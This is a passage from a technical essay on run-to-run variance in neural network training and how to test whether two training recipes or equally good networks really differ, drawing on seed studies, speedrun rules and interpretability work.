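
which is the figure that Cheng and colleagues report. Their observed difference of 1.65 gives $t = 1.85$, and they rightly decline to claim any net change in perplexity.

They describe the benefit of pairing as a drop in the residual standard deviation from 2.25 to 1.55, or about 30%. These numbers are not comparable, because 2.25 is the standard deviation of one recipe's runs and 1.55 is the standard deviation of the differences between two recipes. If the runs had varied independently, the differences would have had a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2.25^2 + 2.59^2} = 3.43$. Pairing cut that by more than half, which implies a correlation of about 0.8 between runs that share a seed.

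But pairing also halves the degrees of freedom, which raises the critical value. An unpaired test on the same six runs has four degrees of freedom and a critical value of 2.776, so it would have detected a difference of 5.50. Pairing lowers this to 3.85, a smaller improvement than the standard deviations suggest. Pairing helps only if the correlation is above roughly 0.6 with three pairs, or about 0.14 with ten.

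At 318 million parameters, pairing made little difference. The threshold is 8.34 with pairs and 8.09 without, if we assume that both versions have the same true spread. That assumption looks doubtful, because the published figures imply that the default run with seed 42 ended at a perplexity of about 35 and the other two between 25 and 29. With only three pairs, one such outlier can keep $t$ low. If two differences are near zero and the third is a large number $D$, the mean and its standard error are both about $D/3$, so $t$ stays near 1 however large $D$ is. Cheng and colleagues' value at this size is 1.01. Dropping seed 42 would not help. The other two differences are close together, but the critical value for two pairs is 12.7, which raises the threshold to 8.7.

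If the true difference were 3.85, equal to the threshold, a study with three pairs would detect it about 61% of the time. With a fixed threshold, the chance would be 50%, because the observed mean difference falls below the true one half the time. But the threshold varies because each study estimates its own standard deviation, and with three pairs that estimate is too low about 63% of the time, which lowers the threshold. For an 80% chance of detection, the true difference would have to be about 5.1.

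Cheng and colleagues suggest that a follow-up with 8 to 10 seeds per size would resolve a net effect of 1 to 2 perplexity points. If their estimated standard deviations are right, eight pairs would give a better than 80% chance of detecting a difference of 2 points at the smaller size, but detecting a difference of 1 would take about 21 pairs. The larger size would need about 25 pairs for a difference of 2 and about 90 for a difference of 1. Those standard deviations come from three pairs each, so the required numbers of pairs could be off by a large factor in either direction.

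The runs are very noisy. A standard deviation of 2.25 at a perplexity of 41.68 is about 0.054 nats, thirty times the spread of Godey and Artzi's ordinary model, and the 318M default is noisier still. Godey and Artzi used the same three seeds and the same kind of paired test. Their p-value for full attention, $3.8 \times 10^{-4}$, implies that three pairs could resolve a difference of about 0.06 in perplexity, or 0.004 nats. At 79M, the corresponding figure is about 0.09 nats. The number of seeds alone is therefore a poor guide to a study's precision.

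Small batches can't be the whole explanation, because the 79M models trained on about 65,000 tokens per update, eight times as many as Kirouane's much steadier models. The perplexities for different kinds of token suggest another cause. For tokens that can be recalled from the last 20 tokens, the default 79M runs had a perplexity of 6.53 with a standard deviation of 2.49, or about 38% of the mean. For new continuations, the category with the rarest successes, perplexity was 372 with a standard deviation of 8.8, or about 2% of the mean. Much of the variation in quality may therefore come from how well each run learned to copy from nearby text, which is close to the ability that the study examines.

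Cheng and colleagues also trained the default 79M model twice with seed 42 and got perplexities of 39.54 and 39.50. If repeating the seed produced as much variation as changing it, a gap this small would occur only about 1% of the time. Rounding differences apparently did not reproduce the seed-to-seed variation here, unlike in the image classifiers of Summers and Dinneen. This is only one repeat, but it is consistent with the strong correlation between paired runs, since pairing can help only if something the seed fixes still affects the model at the end of training. Matched seeds did not always help Kirouane, so a study that plans to rely on pairing should check the correlation in its own runs.

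### Parity fails, but the structural result may survive

These results don't show that SoftPrior and the default perform equally well. The 90% interval for the difference at 79M is $1.65 \pm 2.61$, or −0.96 to 4.26 points of perplexity, so calling them equivalent would require treating differences as large as 4.26 points, about 0.1 nats, as negligible. At the slope of 0.5 per nat used earlier, a gap of that size could account for the entire 0.05 difference in the invented example. At 318M the interval is −7.6 to +3.7 points.

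Even so, there is a fairly good argument that quality does not explain the paper's main structural result. Cheng and colleagues measured "Matching", how much the model's preference for the right token depends on an attention layer's query picking out the correct earlier position. In the earlier of the two attention layers they examined at each size, SoftPrior raised Matching for all three seeds at both sizes. Perplexity got worse in four of those six pairs and better in two. If better models had more Matching, it should have fallen in the four pairs where the model got worse, and if worse models had more, it should have fallen in the other two. Quality could therefore explain all six increases only if its effect on Matching changed direction between pairs.

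This reasoning requires enough pairs, but not a margin or a slope. If SoftPrior had no effect, all six differences would have the same sign with a probability of $2/2^6$, or about 3%. For three pairs the probability is 25%, so agreement among three seeds is weak evidence by itself. Several of the paper's findings at 79M rely on such agreement. The most striking is a drop in perplexity on code identifiers that reappear after a long gap, by 7.68, 14.37 and 21.56 points for the three seeds. Even for this finding, a paired t-test gives a p-value of about 0.07.

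### Resampling seeds and test examples together

The tests so far treat the test set as fixed. That is harmless for loss on millions of tokens, where sampling error is tiny, but many structural measures come from a few dozen prompts. Sellam and colleagues devised the Multi-Bootstrap for experiments in which both the runs and the test examples are limited. A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the data in hand, with replacement, and recomputing the result each time. For $n_s$ runs and $n_x$ examples, one round of the Multi-Bootstrap goes as follows:

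1. Draw $n_s$ runs with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Draw $n_x$ test examples with replacement, independently of the runs.
3. Score every drawn run on every drawn example and average the scores.

After about a thousand rounds of resampling, the spread of the averages approximates the uncertainty of the original average. When two recipes are compared in a paired design, each round uses the same draw of seeds for both. In an unpaired design, each round uses a separate draw of seeds for each recipe but the same draw of examples for both. The p-value for a claimed improvement is the share of rounds in which the difference has the wrong sign.

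Sellam and colleagues measured gender bias in 25 BERT networks by testing how closely a system's links between pronouns and 60 occupations followed real employment statistics. The correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 across networks. They then trained each network further on text with gendered pronouns swapped, which lowered the average correlation from 0.423 to 0.261 (paired p = 0.001). Comparing each network before and after this training made the reduction clear despite the wide range of starting values.

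Next they tested whether training on the swapped text from the beginning would be better. This required 25 new networks, so the comparison was unpaired. The average correlation was another 0.064 lower.

| What the bootstrap resamples | p-value |
|---|---|
| Seeds only | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | 0.053 |
| Both | 0.132 |

A study that resampled only seeds would have reported a highly significant improvement, but it would have shown that improvement only for these 60 occupations. Similarly, when an interpretability study measures a circuit on one fixed set of prompts, its result may not hold for other prompts.

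Resampling seeds requires a fair number of runs. Its guarantee applies as the numbers of runs and examples both grow, and with three runs it can fail completely. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, all three differences at 79M were positive, so every possible resample of them has a positive average. Resampling therefore gives a p-value of 0 for the claim that SoftPrior raises perplexity, and a 95% interval from 0.71 to 3.44. The one-sided t-test gives a p-value of 0.10, and its two-sided interval runs from −2.2 to 5.5. If there were no effect, three differences would all be positive one time in eight, so a p-value of 0 is far too small. A t-test is safer with three to five runs.

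Resampling runs and examples together causes a smaller error in the opposite direction. Some noise is specific to one run on one example, such as when a network happens to get one question wrong. Joint resampling counts the variance of that noise about three times, so the resulting intervals are too wide where this noise dominates, as in Jordan's long-trained classifiers.

Structural measures often have a second source of randomness, because the sparse autoencoder trained on each network has its own seed. Sellam and colleagues had the same problem with five pronoun systems trained on top of each BERT, and they advise averaging over the five systems for each BERT and resampling only the BERTs. This also applies to scores for individual features. Scoring 100 features in each of three networks still gives a sample of three networks, and treating the scores as 300 independent observations will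 produce "significant" differences between recipes that differ only in their seeds.

### A contest that requires repeated runs

Competitions to train small models quickly face the same problem, since an entry can win through a lucky seed. In the modded-nanogpt speedrun, entrants try to train a small language model to a validation loss of 3.28 in as little time as possible. The contest's rules, in *modded nanogpt*, require entrants to provide enough run logs to show at $p<0.01$ that their mean validation loss is at most 3.28.

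A one-sided t-test can check this. The entrant computes

$$t = \frac{3.28 - \bar L}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

and compares it with a critical value that depends on the number of runs, 6.96 for three runs and 3.00 for eight. An entrant's account from 2026, *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026), puts the noise floor at about 0.0014 nats. If that is the standard deviation of single runs, the average loss has to be 0.0056 nats below the target with three runs but only 0.0015 with eight. Extra runs therefore let an entrant stop training slightly sooner and still qualify.

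The rule has a loophole if entrants can choose when to stop adding runs. Someone who computes the p-value after every run and submits as soon as it drops below 0.01 will pass with an inadequate recipe more than 1% of the time. Fixing the number of runs in advance prevents this, in research as well as in speedruns.

The account also shows how to limit the number of runs. The entrants first tried each idea once, which was enough to discard about a third. One change made training 15% faster but left the loss 0.04 nats above the target, about twenty times the standard deviation of a difference between two single runs. The entrants ran the remaining ideas eight times each and treated average effects below about 0.0014 nats as undetectable. For two groups of eight, the smallest significant difference is $1.07s$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of single runs, so their threshold is about right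 if $s$ is 0.0014. They would still miss a true effect of exactly that size about half the time.

They also required every change to the architecture to leave the network's initial output bit-for-bit identical, usually by setting the new parts to zero at the start. This could make seed-matched pairs possible even between different architectures. However, the pairs may not stay correlated through training, because a single-bit change can make two networks diverge widely.

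One track of the speedrun is close to the invented example, because entrants may change only the optimizer and related settings such as the learning rate and the initialization. Prime Intellect, a company that has run automated entries, says that results there must clear a statistical noise floor "to prevent seed hacking", which is trying many seeds and reporting the luckiest. The best of ten runs is on average about 1.5 standard deviations better than the mean, so a team that searched seeds for only one of two recipes could report a quality gap even if the recipes were equally good.

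A significance rule can also include a margin. The guide to *record submissions* for Parameter Golf, a contest with a ten-minute training limit, requires new records to beat the leader by at least 0.005 nats and to include evidence at $p<0.01$. This margin keeps trivial improvements off the leaderboard, whereas an equivalence margin sets an upper limit on the difference.

The speedrun's rule tests only whether a recipe's average loss is below a threshold, so it does not show that two records perform equally well. A recipe with an average loss of 3.20 would qualify, and so would one with 3.279. But entrants have a strong incentive to stop training as soon as they safely can, because lowering the loss further takes more time. Successive records should therefore have nearly the same loss despite different optimizers and architectures, and entrants have already done the repeated runs. A researcher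 who needs loss-matched networks with a known between-run spread could start by retraining a few of these recipes, which takes three minutes a run.

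## Estimates for models trained only once

A speedrun network takes only a few minutes to retrain, but few groups can afford to repeat a large pretraining run. Most large language models are trained only once, so a researcher comparing two of them has to estimate the between-run standard deviation from something other than repeated runs of those models.

Suppose first that someone knows the true value, $\sigma$. Two runs of one recipe then differ by more than

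$$1.96\sqrt{2}\,\sigma \approx 2.77\,\sigma$$

only 5% of the time, and a larger gap is evidence that the recipes differ. Without a value for $\sigma$, the gap says nothing about the recipes. In the invented example, the gap of 0.015 nats is significant only if $\sigma$ is below $0.015/2.77$, or 0.0054 nats. The interpretability score needs its own standard deviation, which would have to be below 0.018 for a difference of 0.05 to count. A team that can't repeat its runs can at least report these two break-even values, so that readers who know how much a similar recipe varies can judge for themselves.

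The factor of 2.77 is too small when $\sigma$ is an estimate. The correct factor is 3.2 if the estimate comes from ten runs and 6.1 if it comes from three.

The team can calculate the slope without $\sigma$ because it knows the losses of the two networks it examined, but it needs $\sigma$ to attribute the difference in loss or score to the optimizer rather than the seed.

### The scatter of the last checkpoints

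Benchmark scores fluctuate from one checkpoint to the next, even late in training. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found that a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, varied by 1.7 points over the last 30 checkpoints. They proposed using this fluctuation as a substitute for variation between runs, because measuring it requires no extra training.

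To test the idea, they trained twenty 1-billion-parameter models, ten differing only in initial weights and ten only in data order. They evaluated about 3,200 checkpoints on 30 benchmarks covering knowledge, mathematics and code, and computed four kinds of noise for each benchmark:

- Initialization noise is the standard deviation over the first ten runs, after averaging each run's score over its final checkpoints.
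- Data-order noise is the same quantity for the other ten runs.
- Full-run checkpoint noise is the average size of the change from one checkpoint to the next, minus the part due to overall improvement.
- Final-checkpoint noise is the standard deviation of the last checkpoints of one run, divided by their mean.

Across benchmarks, final-checkpoint noise correlated strongly with initialization noise (R-squared 0.82), data-order noise (0.86) and full-run noise (0.95). R-squared is the share of variance that a straight line accounts for.

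These correlations show that a benchmark that is noisy in one way is usually noisy in the others. They don't show that the noises are equal in size. Write the score of run $i$ at checkpoint $t$ as

$$Y_{it} = \mu + A_i + e_{it}$$

where $A_i$ is the lasting advantage of that run, with standard deviation $\sigma_A$, and $e_{it}$ is the fluctuation between checkpoints, with standard deviation $\sigma_e$. The scatter within one run estimates $\sigma_e$ and contains no information about $\sigma_A$, because all the checkpoints share the same $A_i$. If the fluctuations are independent, initialization noise averaged over $n$ checkpoints is $\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_e^2/n}$.

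If the runs have no lasting differences, so that $\sigma_A = 0$, then with 20 checkpoints initialization noise is $\sigma_e/\sqrt{20}$, or about $0.22\,\sigma_e$, on every benchmark. The scatter is then more than four times the initialization noise. If $\sigma_A$ is three times $\sigma_e$ on every benchmark, the scatter is only about a third of the initialization noise. The correlation is perfect in both cases, apart from estimation error. To convert one noise into the other, a researcher needs the slope of the line, which R-squared doesn't give.

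The benchmarks also differ widely in how noisy they are, which makes a high correlation easier to get. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Heineman and colleagues found final-checkpoint noise of 0.4% of the mean on PIQA and 54% on a set of 500 mathematics problems. Over a range that wide, the two kinds of noise could differ twofold on many benchmarks and still correlate well. This hardly matters for their purpose, which was to find benchmarks on which small models rank training datasets in the same order as larger ones. For that, it is enough to know which benchmarks are noisier than others.

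Using the scatter between checkpoints to estimate run-to-run variation in held-out loss introduces two further errors. The estimate can be too large because loss is usually still falling. A steady fall of 0.01 nats over the chosen checkpoints produces a standard deviation of about 0.003 nats by itself, more than the spread between Godey and Artzi's runs. The estimate can also be too small, because checkpoints become more alike as the learning rate approaches zero, but separate runs do not.

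A single odd checkpoint can also dominate the estimate. On MMLU, the noise was 1.0% of the mean at 1.5 billion parameters, 2.3% at 7 billion, 0.6% at 13 billion and 1.2% at 32 billion. To see how many checkpoints an estimate needs, Heineman and colleagues repeatedly drew 5 of the 7-billion-parameter model's last 30 checkpoints. In 83% of draws, the standard deviation was less than twice the value for all 30. One odd checkpoint would produce almost exactly this result, because a draw of 5 misses any given checkpoint 25 times in 30 (83%), and a draw that includes the odd one gives a value about 2.4 times too high. Plotting the scores before computing their standard deviation would reveal such a checkpoint.

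Scatter across checkpoints is more useful for rejecting a claim than for supporting one, because a result that holds at every checkpoint could still be a property of the seed. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, a 500-million-parameter model that began on synthetic data beat the ordinary one by 2.93 points on grammar at the last checkpoint. The average difference over the last six checkpoints was −0.28, so the model trailed by about 0.9 points on average over the other five. Its advantage depends on the choice of checkpoint and therefore can't be a stable property of the recipe.

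### Branching from a late checkpoint

A second substitute is to repeat only the end of training. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models learn faster when each training document begins with its web address. Each of its main experiments was a single run. In the main comparison, a 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7 on ten tasks, compared with 55.7 for the standard model.

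To estimate the noise, they took the standard model's checkpoint at 90% of training and completed the run three times, each on a disjoint set of data. The three resulting models averaged 55.7, 55.5 and 55.6, a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On individual tasks, the standard deviation ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 points. A full run took 1,536 GPU-hours, so each extra completion took about 150.

All three endings share the first 90% of training, so they are probably more alike than three independent runs would be. If $Y$ is the final score and $C$ the checkpoint where the branches start, the total variance is

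$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid C)\big] + \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathrm{E}[Y \mid C]\big)$$

Branching from one checkpoint estimates the first term but leaves out the second, the variation due to which checkpoint training reached. The model also has little room to change in the last tenth of training. Gao and colleagues lowered the learning rate along a cosine curve to a tenth of its peak, so the last tenth of steps contributes only about 2% of the learning rate summed over all steps.

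How much run-to-run variation branching misses depends on when the branch starts. In Summers and Dinneen's image classifiers, randomness introduced a tenth of the way through training still produced nearly the full variation, so an early branch may recover most of it. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) describes a design that can measure how much is missed. A branch resumes from the parent's saved weights and optimizer state and trains on the remaining data in a new order, while an independent reference run starts from different initial weights and uses its own data order throughout. The runs use the same learning rates, batch sizes and final decay. Dividing the spread between parent and branch by the spread between parent and reference gives the share of variation captured by branching at that point. A team could measure this share on a small model and use it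 to correct the estimate for a large one, if the share is similar at both sizes.

The shortfall would have to be large to affect Gao and colleagues' main result, because a gain of 1.0 point stays significant as long as the true standard deviation is below 0.36 points, more than three times their estimate. The three runs of the 3-billion-parameter baseline described earlier had a standard deviation of 0.25 on a different set of ten tasks. The gain also reappeared at three other model sizes and with two other collections of training text. If the method did nothing, all six comparisons would show a gain only one time in 64. These repetitions are probably better evidence than the branches.

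Results for single tasks are less certain. Over half of the average gain came from OpenBookQA, where the score rose by 5.2 points. On that task, the three endings varied by only 0.2 points, but the standard model's last five published checkpoints, spaced 16 billion tokens apart, varied by about 1.0. These two substitutes for run-to-run variance therefore differ by a factor of five on the same run, although an estimate from three endings is so imprecise that the true value could be 1.0.

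Branching late in training gives the worst variance estimates for structural measures that settle early. The previous-token heads that Trott studied in Pythia emerge around step 1,000 of 143,000. In the smallest model, they form in layer 3 with some seeds and layer 4 with others. Networks that branched 90% of the way through training would almost certainly all have these heads in the same layer, so a researcher would wrongly conclude that the layer never varies.

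### Borrowing from other models

The remaining option is to use a standard deviation from models that somebody else trained repeatedly. For benchmark scores of models with 7 billion parameters, the obvious source is *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (Madaan, Singh and colleagues, 2024). The last column of the table gives that paper's standard deviations multiplied by 3.2, the factor for an estimate from ten runs.

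| Benchmark | Questions | Between-run standard deviation (points) | Smallest significant gap between two single runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 0.12 | 0.4 |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 0.39 | 1.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,165 | 0.87 | 2.8 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 1.75 | 5.6 |
| COPA | 100 | 2.04 | 6.5 |

These runs differed only in their initial weights. Varying the data order as well would probably have changed the spread of their results little. Kim and colleagues trained a 300-million-parameter model five times varying both the initial weights and the data order, five times varying only the initial weights and five times varying only the data order. The standard deviations of the loss were 0.0082, 0.0076 and 0.0072 nats, respectively.

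Madaan and colleagues observed that the variance stayed fairly constant as scores improved, and suggested that their estimates may apply to longer training. This is plausible for a skill that grows gradually, but MMLU is a counterexample. In its standard format, their 7-billion-parameter models still scored at chance after 210 billion tokens, with a standard deviation of 0.49 points across runs. When they trained a 13-billion-parameter model for longer, its score jumped at around 800 billion tokens. If several runs made that jump at different times, their scores would differ by far more than half a point between the first jump and the last.

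*Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* similarly assumes that the variance on individual questions is the same throughout training, and pools it over eight seeds and ten checkpoints of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model. Fehlauer and colleagues found that disagreement between seeds falls, rises and then falls again during training, which makes the assumption doubtful at this level of detail.

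Changing the hyperparameters can affect run-to-run variance as much as changing the model. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) reports five runs of a 50-million-parameter model whose loss had a standard deviation of 0.0027 nats, after subtracting the noise from the finite test set. With higher learning rates or smaller batches, the standard deviation was up to three times larger. The hypothetical gap of 0.015 nats is about twice the threshold calculated from the smallest standard deviation, but well below the threshold calculated from the largest. A team that used an estimate from the same architecture trained with different hyperparameters could therefore reach the wrong conclusion.

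Variance need not change smoothly with scale either. *A Tale of Two Variances* (2026), on Bayesian deep learning, treats variance as a function of training-set size and warns of spikes, where a single run becomes less reliable despite having more data. Variance may also spike at certain model sizes. Both failed Pythia runs occurred at 410 million parameters. An estimate based on the four smaller sizes would have drawn on forty runs with no failures, which is still compatible with a failure rate of up to 7%.

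A study that trains each model only once can also estimate noise from the effects it measures. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) switched several training choices on and off in 16 combinations. With one seed, it estimated the noise in each effect at 0.0102 nats using Lenth's method, which assumes that most of the choices have no effect and treats the typical size of the measured effects as noise. Repeated runs gave a standard deviation of 0.0036 nats for a single run, which implies a standard error of 0.0018 nats for an effect averaged over all 16 combinations. The estimate from Lenth's method was therefore nearly six times too large, presumably because many of the choices had real effects.

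In that study, fifteen combinations had two runs each and one had five. If all have the same true spread, pooling the runs gives 19 degrees of freedom and puts the standard deviation between 0.0027 and 0.0053 nats. Training each recipe in a large comparison a second time can therefore give a useful estimate of the spread, even though two runs of a single recipe would give only a rough one.

### How studies report seeds

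For *We need to talk about random seeds*, Bethard (2022) searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive of language-processing papers, for articles containing both "random seed" and "neural network", and classified how 85 of them used seeds. He judged the use risky in 48 and found no clear improvement between 2015 and 2021.

Only half of those 48 papers used a single fixed seed. The other 24 trained each architecture with several seeds and compared the results, which is the practice recommended here. Bethard calls this risky because seeds cover a small part of what an architecture can do. A general comparison of architectures should also vary the learning rate and the other hyperparameters. The objection is fair when a paper draws a general conclusion, because several seeds at one learning rate can show that two particular recipes differ, but not that one optimizer always produces different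 internals from another.

Bethard points out that the share with a single seed, 24 of 85, is probably an underestimate, because his sample excluded papers that never mention a seed, and many of those will have used just one. The count covers language processing as a whole, so it doesn't show how often interpretability studies repeat their runs. In *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard (2021) reports his impression, without a count, that published computer vision results almost never combine several runs. He scanned 10,000 seeds and found a gap of nearly 2 points between the best and worst accuracy. If the accuracies were normally distributed, that would correspond to a standard deviation of about 0.25 points.

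*Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (Bui, Savova and Wang, IJCNLP-AACL 2025) cites Bethard's figures for current practice and adds new measurements. Bui, Savova and Wang fine-tuned two pretrained models with ten seeds on each of twelve tasks. For the older model, RoBERTa-large, the standard deviation across seeds (which the paper labels variance) ranged from 0.06 points on a large set of question pairs to 16.8 on COPA.

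RTE, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, appears twice in their results because two benchmark collections include it. RoBERTa-large averaged 85.0 with a standard deviation of 1.5 in one collection, and 72.9 with a standard deviation of 16.7 in the other. The second result would occur if about a third of the runs had done no better than guessing and the rest had scored around 85. So even with the same model and task, a standard deviation borrowed from one set of runs could have been wrong by a factor of eleven for the other.

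### Whether to demand more runs

Many researchers would object that nobody can train a large model several times to satisfy a reviewer. The twenty 1-billion-parameter runs by Heineman and colleagues took 23,000 GPU-hours, and leading models require far more. Trott considers a related objection, that most models come without extra seeds or checkpoints, so it is too hard to test whether findings generalize. He replies that the tests are still needed even if they are difficult. Researchers can already use Pythia and OLMo 2, an open model family, and a study of where a component sits in the network needs several seeds but not necessarily checkpoints from throughout training. He accepts that closing the gap fully would probably require institutions to coordinate.

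This answers the objection when the claim is about how one recipe behaves. It helps less when a team compares recipes, because the public collections contain no runs with the team's new optimizer.

The need for repeated runs also depends on the claim. Trott distinguishes idiographic research, which describes an individual case, from nomothetic research, which looks for general laws. Someone who wants to know how a particular deployed model does arithmetic can study that model alone. A claim that an optimizer produces cleaner circuits is about a distribution of networks, so one training run isn't sufficient, even when more runs are expensive.

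A team can often repeat the comparison at a smaller size. Training compute grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of tokens. If both shrink tenfold, a run takes a hundredth of the compute, and ten small runs of each of two recipes add only 10% to the compute used for one large pair. From the small runs, the team can estimate standard deviations for both loss and structure and check whether the structural difference appears at all across seeds. Small runs can't rule out an instability that occurs only at full size, but the team can look for loss spikes in the training logs of its two large runs.

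## Comparisons of equally good networks: how much their internals and behaviour differ

If repeated runs put the average losses of the team's two optimizers within the equivalence margin, and the two networks the team examined have the same held-out loss, a difference in quality no longer explains the gap between the networks' interpretability scores. Chance still might, because networks trained with the same recipe to the same loss can differ in their neurons, their answers to unusual questions and their usefulness for later tasks.

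### Few neurons recur from seed to seed

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, counted the neurons that reappear when the same model is trained again. They recorded every neuron's activations on 100 million tokens in five GPT-2 runs at each of two sizes, all from the Stanford collection described earlier. They then used essentially the same procedure as Nandan and colleagues, measuring how similar each neuron was to its best match in another run and subtracting its similarity to the best match in a randomly rotated copy of that run's layers.

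Without the subtraction, the highest of tens of thousands of correlations would be well above zero even if no neuron in the other run really corresponded. Gurnee and colleagues compared run a with each of the other four. The excess correlation of neuron $i$ is the average advantage of the real neurons over the random mixtures in the rotated layers,

$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m \in \{b,c,d,e\}}\left(\max_j \rho_{ij}^{m} - \max_j \bar\rho_{ij}^{m}\right)$$

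where $\rho_{ij}^{m}$ is its correlation with neuron $j$ of run $m$, and $\bar\rho_{ij}^{m}$ the correlation with mixture $j$. A neuron whose best matches are 0.90, 0.85, 0.88 and 0.87, with a baseline of 0.30 each time, has an excess of 0.575. Gurnee and colleagues set the same cutoff of 0.5 for universal neurons, and they acknowledge that no principle dictates it.

In the larger GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) passed, compared with 4.16% in the smaller GPT-2 and 1.26% in the 160-million-parameter Pythia model. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that universal neurons may become rarer as models grow, but the Pythia model has less than a third as many as the smaller GPT-2, despite having the same number of layers and neurons. The two models differ in training data, dropout and how they encode word order, so these differences may matter more than size.

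Gurnee and colleagues do not give the loss of each run, so readers cannot verify that the five networks are equally good. The neuron matches provide a partial check. A typical neuron's correlation with its best match was only 0.049 higher in the most similar run than in the least similar one, so none of runs b to e looks like a failure. But every comparison starts from run a, and a fault in run a would lower all four correlations. Using each run in turn as the starting point would remove this reliance on run a without any new training, and show how much the share of universal neurons varies.

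Although only 1 to 5% of neurons recur across runs, the others may still carry the same information, spread over them differently. Gurnee and colleagues cite older work on image networks in which different seeds learned the same low-dimensional subspaces but not the same individual directions. Some properties of the neuron population as a whole were also very stable. In all five of the larger GPT-2 runs, neurons that raise the probability of a particular group of tokens became more common from the middle of the network onwards, and near the end, neurons that lower such probabilities largely replaced them. Counts of neuron types by depth would therefore be nearly the same with any seed, although a particular neuron would usually have no counterpart in another run.

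Explanations of individual predictions vary too. In *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, Madhyastha and Jain (2019) trained text classifiers with ten seeds each and listed the words most important to each network's predictions. On average, 40 to 60% of these words differed between seeds. If this figure is the Jaccard distance they define (one minus the fraction of words on either list that appear on both), two lists of ten would still share about six or seven words. The results are dated, since the classifiers were small convolutional and recurrent networks. The networks were also not equally good. The accuracy of the convolutional ones had a standard deviation of 2.65 points on a set of tweets about drug side effects.

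### Three seeds, three kinds of explanation

*The Explainability Illusion* (Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli, 2026), a much newer study, has better evidence that its networks are equally good. It concerns vision transformers, which cut a picture into square patches and treat each patch as a token. They add a class token, and a final layer called the head predicts the picture's class from that token alone. Researchers often apply the head to the patch tokens as well, to map where in the picture the network detects, say, an elephant. Schaffer and colleagues asked whether these maps have to make sense.

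Their structural measure, $\mathcal{A}$, is the share of pictures in which patches on the object score higher on average than patches in the background. They call a network aligned if $\mathcal{A}$ is at least two thirds, inverted if it is below one third, and unexplainable in between.

They then trained hundreds of small vision transformers on artificial pictures, each with an 8-by-8-pixel object somewhere in a 20-by-20 field of noise. One group, which had 81 configurations with three seeds each, learned to match each picture to a paired vector, much as CLIP matches pictures to captions. In one configuration, the three seeds produced an aligned network, an inverted one and an unexplainable one.

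That configuration is a selected case, so we cannot infer from it how often seeds disagree so completely. The data also had a strong influence. In this group, networks tended to be aligned when object and background had similar variance, and inverted when the variances were very different. Schaffer and colleagues support the claim of equal quality with plots of training loss and retrieval accuracy for every configuration. They left out the 11 of 243 runs that did not converge, a decision based on quality and not on the maps. They did not set an equivalence margin, but a small difference in loss seems unlikely to explain an inverted map.

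Large public classifiers with similar accuracy also differ by this much. The table compares networks of one architecture trained on the same photographs, with and without sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), an optimizer designed to find weights around which the loss stays low.

| Classifier | Accuracy (%) | $\mathcal{A}$ (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, without SAM | 91.9 | 98.7 |
| ViT-B/16, with SAM | 92.4 | 6.4 |
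| ViT-B/32, without SAM | 87.3 | 97.7 |
| ViT-B/32, with SAM | 89.1 | 14.4 |

SAM may well invert the maps, since the pattern appears at both patch sizes. But each row is a single network, the recipes may differ in other settings such as data augmentation, and the artificial pictures showed that changing the seed can be enough to invert a map. Near-equal accuracy rules out a difference in accuracy as the cause, but not a difference in seed or other settings.

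### Identical outputs with opposite maps

Matching networks perfectly on performance would not ensure that their internals match. Schaffer and colleagues prove that a toy transformer can compute the best possible classifier with infinitely many settings of its weights, some aligned and some inverted, all with identical outputs on every input.

Let patch $n$ carry an amount of evidence $a_n$ for some class, along with a constant 1. The attention layer adds up both quantities over all $N$ patches, multiplies the sums by a number $\alpha$, and adds the result to every token. The class token starts at zero, so it ends with $\alpha\sum a$ and $\alpha N$. The head divides the first by the second, and $\alpha$ cancels:

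$$\frac{\alpha\sum a}{\alpha N} = \frac{\sum a}{N}$$

A patch token keeps its own evidence as well, because the residual connection adds what was there before. The head therefore gives it the score

$$\frac{a_n + \alpha\sum a}{1 + \alpha N}$$

which does depend on $\alpha$. Take four patches, with evidence 7 on the object and 1 on each of the others.

| $\alpha$ | Class token | Object patch | Background patch |
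|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| −1 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 2.51 | 2.50 |

The prediction is the same in every row, but the map is aligned in the first row, inverted in the second and almost blank in the third. No loss computed from the outputs can distinguish these networks on any test set. The toy model has only one attention layer and uses one-dimensional pictures, and the theorem does not predict which solution a real training run will reach. It does show that, in principle, two networks can be equally good in every respect that a test could measure and still get opposite values on a structural measure.

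### Equal scores on the standard test, unequal behaviour elsewhere

Equally good networks usually produce different outputs, and some differ greatly on inputs that the standard test leaves out. The best-known demonstration is *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019), which fine-tuned one pretrained BERT 100 times on MNLI, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the initial weights of the small classifier on top and in the order of the training examples. Their accuracy on the standard test ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%.

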